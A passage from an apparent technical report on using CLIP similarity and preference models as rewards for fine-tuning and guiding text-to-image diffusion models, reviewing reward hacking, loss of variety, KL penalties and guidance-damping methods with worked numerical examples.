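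## CLIP similarity as a reward for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning stores the effect of the reward in the model's weights, so the generator can then run at normal speed without CLIP, whereas CLIP guidance repeats its computation for every image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on a score for how attractive an image looks. For the prompt "wolf", guidance raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image, while the fine-tuned model reached 6.63 and took four seconds. The gap is large, though the comparison covers only 50 images of one subject. Optimizing more strongly for a score also increases the effect of the score's errors on the images.

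### The objective

The score becomes a reward r(x₀, c) for a finished picture x₀ and its prompt c. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise the average reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x₀, c)]

The average is over the training prompts and the images the model generates for them. Ordinary diffusion training compares the model's predictions with real images, but here the only feedback is the score of the model's own output. The two main ways to compute the weight updates are policy gradients, which require only the score, and backpropagation, which also requires the score's gradient.

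### Policy gradients

Black and colleagues call their method DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). It treats each denoising step as a random choice. The sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network, so the probability of any particular step is easy to compute. The gradient of the objective is

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

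Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average reward from each picture's reward and divide by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced above-average pictures more likely and those that produced below-average pictures less likely. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.20 for one entry, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.25. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.1² = 5. If the finished picture scores above average, the update moves the mean towards 0.25. If it scores below average, the update moves the mean away from 0.25.

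The reward doesn't show which of the 50 steps helped, so every step gets the same credit. Averaging out the resulting noise takes many pictures, and DDPO generates 256 per round.

Subtracting each prompt's average reward also cancels the text's own offset in the CLIP score, because that offset is the same for every picture of one prompt. The image's offset remains, so the model can still raise its reward by drawing pictures that score well with almost any text.

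Rectified-flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 need an extra step, because their usual sampler makes no random choices after the starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add randomness by changing each step of size Δ to

zₜ₋Δ = zₜ − Δ·(v + (σ²/2t)·ε̂) + σ·√Δ·ξ

Here ε̂ = zₜ + (1 − t)·v is the estimated noise in the picture, ξ is fresh noise and σ sets the amount of randomness. The sampler removes slightly more of the old noise than usual, which lowers the variance by about σ²Δ, and the fresh noise adds σ²Δ back. The pictures therefore follow the same distribution as before, but the sampling steps now vary randomly, and training can reinforce some of these variations.

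Training then uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from language-model training. The model draws a group of pictures for each prompt, and the update weights each picture by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps during training and 40 for the final images, which saves a lot of computation. Their fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. The reward in that experiment came from GenEval's own detection rules, not CLIP similarity, so the result shows how strong the optimiser is but provides little evidence about CLIP as a reward.

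In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply GRPO to both ordinary diffusion and rectified flow. They give all pictures in a group the same starting noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking (a rise in reward without real improvement) in their video experiments. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that this kind of training has grown very rapidly since mid-2025, including for video, speech and 3D objects, and describes visual models as more prone to reward hacking.

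### Backpropagation through the sampler

CLIP similarity is differentiable, so training can use its gradient directly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a method that passes the gradient from the finished picture back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights. To save memory, DRaFT trains only low-rank (LoRA) adapters and recomputes activations during the backward pass instead of storing them.

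Passing the gradient through all 50 steps was a poor choice because the gradient tends to explode as the number of steps grows. DRaFT-K passes it through only the last K steps, and K = 1 gave the best reward for the computing time. Although the last step only adds fine detail, training on it also changes what the earlier steps do, because every step uses the same adapters. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching the adapters on for only part of the process.

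Another variant, DRaFT-LV, makes several slightly noisy copies of the finished image and sums the gradients from the resulting predictions. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and used roughly 10% more computation. On the attractiveness score, it was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. An earlier method, ReFL, is similar to DRaFT-1 but applies the reward to the estimated clean image at a random late step.

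Backpropagation is faster, but it may be more prone to reward hacking. It follows CLIP's own gradient, which can lead to the pixel patterns that fool CLIP during guidance, whereas a policy gradient can reinforce such a pattern only after the model happens to draw it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that suspected this for the same reason. It remains a hypothesis, and policy gradients can also find shortcuts that are visible in the picture.

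### Adding a penalty for a concept

To train a model away from dogs, a developer can subtract the similarity to "a dog" from another reward:

R(x₀, c) = r(x₀, c) − λ·cos(CLIP(x₀), CLIP("a dog"))

The first term should reward what the picture is supposed to show. Without it, the model could avoid dogs by drawing blank walls. If the training prompt is "a dog on a beach", the first term should score the picture against "a beach", because the full prompt would reward the dog that the second term penalizes. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

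Clark and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind with an object detector, OWL-ViT, in place of CLIP. For the prompt "a farmer market", they trained the model to reduce both the detector's scores for "a person" and "people" and the areas of the detected boxes. Most of the pictures had people in the background before training, and all of them showed only vegetables afterwards. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one prompt, and nobody counted the people with a different detector or checked whether people also disappeared from other scenes.

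A detector also shows more clearly than CLIP when the model has stopped producing dogs. CLIP similarity still varies between pictures without dogs, and GRPO can exaggerate this variation when it normalises scores within each group. If four pictures score 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30 for "a dog", and only the last two contain one, their normalised scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Four empty lawns that score 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.16 have normalised scores of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the penalty would push harder against the highest-scoring lawn than against either picture of a dog.

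A threshold would avoid this. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with a reward of 1 above a fixed score and 0 below it, and the model learned from these rewards. In a penalty, every picture below the threshold would get the same value, so the four lawns would cause no update. Neither would a set of pictures that all contain a dog. Black and colleagues had a similar problem with "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never drew correctly. They argue that the model could improve on this prompt only because training on other prompts carried over. A dog penalty should therefore use at least some prompts that produce a dog in some pictures but not others.

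### Experiments with CLIP similarity itself

Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIP similarity as the only reward, using several methods:

| Training method | CLIP score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.363 |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse pictures | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.421 |

A policy gradient method (DanceGRPO) and a method that backpropagates through the reward (ReFL) reached almost the same CLIP score. But CLIP was also the reward that both methods were trained on, so the scores don't show whether the pictures improved. In GLIDE, higher CLIP scores went with lower human ratings.

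The experiments that combined CLIP with another reward are more informative because Xue and colleagues also measured GenEval, which relies mainly on an object detector. The other reward was HPSv2.1, a version of the preference model HPSv2:

| Model | Reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
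| | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| Flux | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

On Flux, training on HPSv2.1 alone made the model worse at drawing the requested objects. Adding CLIP similarity reversed this and left the GenEval score slightly above its original value. This is the best evidence in this report that raw CLIP similarity can be a useful reward, at least when combined with another. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding CLIP made no difference to the GenEval score. Sample images looked unnatural and "oily" after training on HPSv2.1 alone, and more natural when CLIP was added.

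These results are for steering towards a prompt, where CLIP helps because it recognises the main objects. A penalty for "a dog" relies on the same ability. But a model can satisfy the penalty in many more ways than it can satisfy a prompt, so success with prompts doesn't show that the penalty would work.

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned consistency models, which generate a picture in one or a few steps. They compared CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score as rewards, according to Hong and colleagues. Shekhar and Zhang report results as good as or better than policy-gradient methods on automatic measures and with human judges. They also penalised the model for moving too far from the original model, so the results don't show that CLIPScore is safe to maximise without such a penalty.

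The LAION aesthetic predictor, the attractiveness score mentioned earlier, also provides some evidence. Black and colleagues describe it as a linear model on CLIP's image vector, trained on 176,000 human ratings. It therefore computes w·u plus a constant, where u is the image vector and w is fixed. If u has length 1, the similarity to a fixed text such as "a dog" has the same form, with the text vector in place of w. When Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic score, the pictures first improved and then became nearly identical. DDPO turned realistic animals into artistic drawings, probably because most of the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were artworks.

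Penalizing similarity to "a dog" also pushes every picture along one fixed direction in CLIP's space, so it could reduce variety in the same way. Rewarding similarity to the prompt should be less likely to do this, because the target changes with each prompt.

### PickScore and HPSv2

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP and learn from people who see two pictures generated for the same prompt and pick the better one. Fine-tuning then adjusts CLIP so that the chosen picture has the higher similarity to the prompt. The usual loss turns the two similarities, s₁ and s₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first picture:

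P(first) = exp(τ·s₁) / (exp(τ·s₁) + exp(τ·s₂))

The factor τ has the same role as in CLIP's original training. If τ is 100 and the similarities are 0.22 and 0.21, the predicted probability is 73%, so small differences in these scores can matter. For example, when Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2.1, its PickScore rose from 0.202 to 0.217. With a factor of 100, that gap would correspond to a preference of about 82%.

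The fine-tuned models still reduce the image and the text to one vector each and compare them with a cosine. They may handle arrangement and counting somewhat better than CLIP, because both pictures in a pair often contain the right objects and a person may choose the one that also has the right number. But people also choose pictures for their colour and detail, so their choices are a weaker signal about arrangement and counting. Negation probably improves little, since few users write prompts that say what should be missing. The training also doesn't specifically teach the models to ignore written words or misleading pixel patterns.

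CLIP gives some pictures higher scores with every text. This error may even become stronger in a preference model, where it is useful because people like some pictures better regardless of the prompt. A generator can then raise the reward by making every picture more colourful or detailed.

This is roughly what happened when Clark and colleagues trained a model on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The trained model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time. However, training also gave the model a general preference for detail, so it sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple style.

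Other researchers report similar problems. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes low variety and oversaturated textures as common results of reward fine-tuning. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images during training. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for diverging from the original model, their quality scores did not fall, but the images became less varied.

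### Writing the answer in the picture

Black and colleagues report an example of reward hacking in a model they trained on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The model learned to label its images with text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas".

The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the description's similarity to the prompt, measured with BERTScore rather than CLIP. CLIP's confusion of written words with objects may still have contributed through LLaVA's image encoder, but LLaVA's language model could also have relied on the text. DDPO learned the shortcut without access to the reward's gradient.

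Black and colleagues also used the file size of the compressed image as a reward, which is computed without a learned model. When they rewarded large files, the pictures eventually turned into noise. Replacing CLIP with a more exact measure therefore doesn't help if the measure leaves out most of what makes a good picture.

### How rewards affect each other's measures

Hong and colleagues tested several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. It generates images one token at a time instead of by denoising, so the results bear more directly on the rewards than on diffusion models. The rewards were HPS (the HPSv2 score), GDino (a reward from the object detector Grounding DINO), ORM (a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and HPS and GDino together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

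Each reward mainly improved its own family of measures. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered scores for whether the right objects were present. Training on GDino or ORM raised the reward itself but lowered human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. PickScore, VQAScore and a broader measure called UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently under any reward. With HPS alone, the measures started to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

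Training with HPS produced images with bright, oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, Hong and colleagues also found distorted or duplicated things, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how much more often these flaws occurred than before training.

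The results for HPS partly contradict those of Xue and colleagues, who found that HPSv2.1 improved both PickScore and GenEval on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The quality of the original model may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues also tested their models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the pictures:

| Janus-Pro model | Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
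| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

HPS improved all three ratings for the small model, but it made the larger one less realistic and slightly less consistent with the prompt. Xue and colleagues' results follow the same pattern: HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval scores on the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 and lowered them on the much stronger Flux. A flawed reward may greatly improve a weak model but harm a strong one, which has less room for improvement and more quality to lose. Two pairs of models are too few to establish this, but they suggest that good results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer generators.

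### Can a reward see distorted objects?

To find out why the distortions survived training, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people judged free of artifacts and another with visible artifacts for the same prompt. A reward passes if it scores the clean picture higher, and a tie counts as half:

| Reward | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
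| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. HPS therefore does no better than guessing, and the aesthetic score rates the flawed picture higher more often than chance would explain. Both build on CLIP. The test didn't include raw CLIP similarity, but that measure probably misses the same flaws, since a dog with five legs still matches "a dog" well. CLIP isn't the only problem, though, because MANIQA did worst and Hong and colleagues don't count it among the CLIP-based rewards.

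ORM and GDino look almost as bad as HPS, but they gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, GDino chose the clean picture 78% of the time and ORM 74%, close to ArtifactReward. Ties are less harmful than wrong preferences during training because they don't discourage distortions but don't encourage them either. The aesthetic score is therefore a riskier reward than GDino, by more than you would expect from their scores of 0.42 and 0.58.

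ArtifactReward is the addition that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure used around 200 labelled pictures to rewrite the question repeatedly, without retraining the model, until the answers separated clean pictures from flawed ones. The final question includes instructions to look for problems such as blending errors and to disregard deliberate artistic style. The paper doesn't describe keeping the pictures used to refine the question separate from those in the test, so 0.80 may be too high.

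The results after training are stronger evidence. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS, the WISE realism rating rose from 0.452 to 0.576 for the small model and from 0.475 to 0.661 for the large one. Realism also rose when they added it to each of the other rewards they tried. The aesthetic rating usually fell, for example from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model with HPS, and they attribute this drop to less exaggerated colours. But the judge on WISE is another vision-language model, and the paper doesn't include a human comparison of the trained models. Some of the improvement could come from features that raise both the reward and the judge's rating but that people wouldn't notice.

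### Combining rewards

Rewards are difficult to add because they use different scales. Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and the aesthetic score a weight of 0.05, because the gradients differed greatly in size. They chose these weights by looking at the pictures. Xue and colleagues instead normalise each reward within its group and add the resulting advantages, so that no reward dominates just because its values vary more. Clark and colleagues also trained separate adapters for PickScore and HPSv2 and mixed them afterwards, which lets a user change the balance without retraining.

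Combining rewards helps most when they make different mistakes. HPS and GDino together gave more stable and moderate gains than either alone. On the larger Janus-Pro model, the pair raised all three WISE ratings above those of the model before fine-tuning, whereas HPS alone lowered two. The pictures were still oversaturated and contained distorted objects, because neither reward reliably penalises distortion. PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from CLIP, so they probably share more errors than HPS and GDino do.

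To penalize a concept, it would be sensible to combine an object detector for it with CLIP similarity to the rest of the prompt and ArtifactReward for distortions. If the concept is "dog", ArtifactReward alone would not penalize a realistic dog, and the detector alone might miss a dog distorted beyond recognition.

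## Why raising the score stops improving the images, and what limits it

When fine-tuning or guidance keeps raising a score, the images often improve for a while and then get worse or all start to look alike. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The score may leave out part of what people want. Maximising the average score may remove variety, whatever the score measures. Guidance may sample from a different distribution than the intended one. Or the score may be so sensitive to tiny changes in the image that following its gradient produces meaningless patterns.

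### Rewards that leave things out

Clark and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, write that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards" and that finding these gaps is a crucial step in fixing the reward (quoted by Jena and colleagues in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). ArtifactReward and combined rewards follow this approach.

There is direct evidence that CLIP similarity is deficient in this sense. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, fine-tuned a model with CLIP similarity as the only reward and tracked three other scores. ICT measures how well the image fits the text, while HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. The table gives the change from the original model:

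| Score | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

ICT rose along with CLIP, so the images probably fit their prompts better. But the two preference scores fell, and HP fell fastest in the last 100 steps, when CLIP gained little. Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain with almost no drop in the preference scores. Early stopping is therefore an easy remedy, provided that developers track a score other than CLIP. The experiment had no human raters, so the loss of quality is an estimate from other reward models.

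Ba and colleagues also tested how often each score was higher for the image that people preferred. This happened 60.3% of the time for CLIP, compared with 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. Guessing would give 50%. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from the group's earlier work, which may inflate ICT's result but would not easily explain CLIP's low one.

Another cause, according to Ba and colleagues, is that the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts. Earlier methods minimise C − R, where R is the reward and C is the same constant for every prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that this shared target pushes some prompts' scores past what a good picture can reach. The constant can't do this by itself, because it disappears from the gradient, so the problem must be that training keeps raising the score after a prompt has reached its limit.

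The paper's own comparison gives this idea little support. Training on four rewards with ordinary weighted sums made between 2.6% and 3.7% of images worse on all four. Training with separate targets for each prompt, but without the rest of the method, made 3.5% or 6.7% worse on all four, depending on how the targets were set.

The full method did better. It generates 50 images per prompt in advance and keeps those that no other image beats across the four rewards. Training then moves the scores of new images towards theirs. GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of collapse, and if it finds any, the program drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This removed CLIP and HPS and kept ICT and HP. Only 2.4% of the final images were worse on all four rewards, and ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons. On a different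 set of prompts, the new image had the higher CLIP score only 44% of the time, so higher CLIP scores evidently don't explain why people preferred these images.

### Why maximising an average removes variety

Jena and colleagues argue that a better reward would not prevent the collapse. They consider a model that can produce any distribution of images, p(x), and training that maximises only the average reward, Σ p(x)·r(x), where r(x) is the reward for image x. If the model sometimes produces an image that scores below the best one, shifting that probability to the best image raises the average. The average is therefore highest when the model always produces the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or any mixture of images that tie for the highest score. The proof makes no assumption about the training algorithm and applies to almost any reward.

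This also explains why dropout failed as a remedy. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the reward model during training, but the variety of the images still collapsed, even at dropout rates above 95%. Averaged over the random choices, a reward with dropout is another reward with its own highest-scoring image.

Real models can't produce every possible distribution, especially if training changes only a small adapter. Jena and colleagues still found a severe loss of variety when training adapters. After they trained SDXL on PickScore, its pictures of an astronaut riding a unicorn scored highly but had nearly the same pose and background.

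They conclude that reward hacking is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards. This is convincing for the loss of variety, since maximising even a perfect reward would leave a single picture, and the proof explains why the astronauts look alike. But that single picture would be excellent, so the proof can't explain a loss of quality such as extra limbs.

Suppose a model draws three pictures with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33. The average reward is about 0.304. Always drawing the third picture raises the average to 0.33, so pure maximisation collapses to that picture, although the original model almost never drew it and its reward is only 0.02 higher than the second picture's. This happens whether the third picture shows a beautiful dog or has the word "dog" written all over it.

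### KL penalties

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the original distribution p₀. The penalty is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, multiplied by a weight β:

J = Σ p(x)·r(x) − β·Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x))

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, derive the distribution that maximises an objective of this kind. For finished images it is

p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

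where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three pictures, this gives:

| | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 0.01, the formula multiplies the second picture's probability by e (about 2.7) and the third's by e³ (about 20), relative to the first. That gives 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum of 1.86 gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.001, the factors are e¹⁰ and e³⁰, so the model draws one of the first two pictures only about once in 12 million attempts.

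A model that always draws the third picture has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, from the original model. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, so the objective is 0.33 − 0.046 = 0.284, less than the original model's 0.304. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0046, so the collapsed model's objective is about 0.325, higher than the original's.

Even at β = 0.01, the third picture becomes 11 times as common as before. The penalty depends on how rare a picture was, not how good it is, so it limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. The right β also depends on the scale of the reward. CLIPScore multiplies CLIP similarity by 2.5, so β must also be 2.5 times as large to have the same effect.

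A KL penalty could suit concept removal better than it suits general image quality. Suppose the original model draws a dog 99% of the time, and that CLIP similarity to "a dog" is 0.30 with a dog and 0.15 without one. If the reward is minus the similarity, pictures without a dog score 0.15 higher. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, this multiplies their odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and raises their share from 1% to over 99.99%. A difference of 0.01 between two pictures of empty lawns changes their relative odds only by a factor of e. At β = 0.1, however, the penalty would also preserve most of the dogs, and only about 4% of the pictures would have none. These figures assume that the CLIP gap reflects whether there is a dog.

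Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished images exactly. Jena and colleagues therefore use an upper bound, which comes down to adding the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at each step. Deng and colleagues avoid computing Z by comparing two pictures, a and b, for the same prompt. At the optimum,

log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β

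and their method trains the model to make both sides equal, using the probabilities of the whole denoising process instead of only the finished image. For the second and first pictures in the example, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

To test the penalty, Deng and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO without a penalty eventually produced similar pictures for every name, while their method with β = 10 still produced pictures of the requested animals. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

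The main practical difficulty is finding the weight. Jena and colleagues tried eight values at 32 H100 GPU hours each, or 256 hours for one combination of model and reward. The best weight also differed between models. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and worked best at 0.1.

### Going back part of the way to the original model

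A developer who trained a LoRA adapter can weaken its effect afterwards by setting its strength α between 0 and 1, as with a concept slider. Jena and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to penalising changes in the weights during training. They approximate the training loss near the trained solution by a quadratic function. Adding a penalty of the same shape and strength c, centred on the original weights, moves the minimum to α = 1/(1 + c). A penalty as strong as the loss (c = 1) therefore gives α = 0.5.

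Scaling the adapter weakens it equally at every denoising step, and a KL penalty has a similar limitation. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because early steps determine which kind of picture appears, while later steps add detail. In their example of a one-dimensional distribution with two clusters, the sampler can reach either cluster from very noisy points, but once most of the noise is gone it only moves within one.

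Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, therefore begins with the original model and gradually switches to the fine-tuned one. At each step it mixes their predictions:

ε̃ = γ·ε_original + (1 − γ)·ε_tuned, with γ = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^q

Here t falls from T at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture, so γ falls from 1 to 0. With q = 2, which they used for their sample images, the original model still has a weight of 0.75 halfway through and 0.44 after three quarters of the steps.

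They compared the three remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained separately on PickScore and HPSv2. To measure variety, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the original model's images. One measure compared only how widely the images spread in a feature space, so a general change of style didn't count as a loss of variety. After training on PickScore, Annealed Importance Guidance gave the best combinations of reward and variety on both models. Its advantage was smaller after training on HPSv2. Of the other two, scaled adapters usually did better on PickScore and KL penalties on HPSv2.

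In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people also preferred Annealed Importance Guidance to plain DRaFT for variety and quality. But the study didn't include KL penalties or scaled adapters, so it doesn't show that people can see a difference between the remedies. Annealed Importance Guidance needs predictions from both models at most steps, which roughly doubles the number of network runs.

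Jena and colleagues used CLIP only to evaluate the images. Training on PickScore or HPSv2 without a remedy lowered the CLIP score below the original model's. Annealed Importance Guidance usually kept the score higher than scaled adapters did, except on prompts for photographs, where the fine-tuned models' cartoonish style lowered their scores.

The method may be a poor choice for concept removal because it assumes that every kind of picture the original model generates has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues think this usually holds for style but may fail for the number or arrangement of objects. If the reward penalises dogs, the original model could still place a dog during the early steps, and the fine-tuned model would have to remove it when most of the layout is fixed.

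### Guidance that misses its target

Guidance can also fail even when the reward is good and the target distribution is sensible. Its usual target is the distribution that a KL penalty leads to, with 1/β replaced by the guidance strength λ. Reaching this target exactly would keep some variety at moderate strengths. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that the usual methods don't reach the target even in very simple cases.

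These methods score only a few of the pictures that the noisy image could still become, often just one, instead of averaging over all of them. Dandapanthula and Boffi find large errors even when they assume that the sampled pictures are perfectly realistic rather than blurred like a one-step estimate.

Suppose images are single numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance σ² = 0.5, and the reward is −(x − 2.5)². The best possible value is then 2.5. At λ = 3, their formulas give:

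| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exact guidance | 1.88 | 0.125 |
| Guidance with one sampled picture | 3.07 | 0.025 |

With c = λσ², which is 1.5 here, exact guidance moves the mean a fraction 2c/(1 + 2c) of the way to the best value and divides the variance by 1 + 2c. With one sampled picture, the fraction is √(πc)·e⁻ᶜ·erfi(√c), where erfi is the imaginary error function, and the variance is divided by e²ᶜ. This fraction is more than 1 here, so the mean overshoots the best value, and the variance is about a fifth of what exact guidance gives. The reward in this example is a smooth curve with one peak, so neither a complicated neural network nor a hidden shortcut can be causing the overshoot or the lost variance.

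The benefit of sampling more pictures grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the results with k pictures stay within a distance proportional to √(log k) of the results with one. Going from 8 pictures to 64 takes eight times the computation but raises that limit by only about 40%.

They propose reward damping instead, which weakens the guidance while much of the picture is still undecided:

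λᵤ = λ / (1 + 2λ·sᵤ²), with sᵤ² = σ²·(1 − u)² / ((1 − u)² + u²·σ²)

Here u runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished picture, and sᵤ² is the remaining uncertainty about that picture. In the example, the guidance strength starts at 0.75, reaches 1 halfway through and ends at 3. Guidance can be weaker at the start because later steps may still lead to a high-scoring picture without it. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this schedule makes the guidance exact. Real images have no single known variance, so users have to choose σ by trial and error.

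Damping doesn't help guidance steer between distant groups of pictures. Suppose half of a model's pictures belong to a group with a reward of 0 and half to a distant group with a reward of −R. Exact guidance would produce a picture from the better group with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 88% when λR = 2. But if the reward is constant within each group, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance has no effect. Half of the pictures still come from the worse group, no matter how many sampled pictures guidance uses.

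Generating n pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward solves this, because the probability that at least one comes from the better group is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 94% for four pictures. Pictures with and without a dog could form two such groups. CLIP similarity varies within each group, but its gradient may still point towards a less recognisable dog instead of a picture without one.

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested both remedies on points spread over the squares of a checkerboard, with a reward that is highest at one location. In the table, spread is the total variance of the points:

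| Method | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, one sampled picture | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, eight sampled pictures | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided results | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided results | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 guided results, with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plain guidance left the points too spread out here because it couldn't move many of them to distant squares. Choosing the best of four results left them too concentrated, with a higher reward than the exact target but less than a quarter of its spread. Damping corrected this, but generating four results still takes four times as much computation as generating one.

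Damping adds no computation to guidance in the FLUX.1 image generator. A guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with or without damping, while sampling eight images took 37 to 76 seconds. When the reward was the amount of blue, plain guidance turned a fox's fur blue, while damping kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. The evidence is persuasive but limited, because each condition had only four images and nobody collected human ratings.

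A quantitative test is less favourable to guidance. The reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that a picture of a diner clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE" on a neon sign. The average reward was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with plain guidance and 0.83 with damping. Plain guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, which is a failure to optimise rather than ordinary reward hacking. With 20 images per condition, the small gain from damping could be chance. Choosing the best of 16 unguided images gave 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 for the best of 16 with damping.

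### Rewards that change sharply

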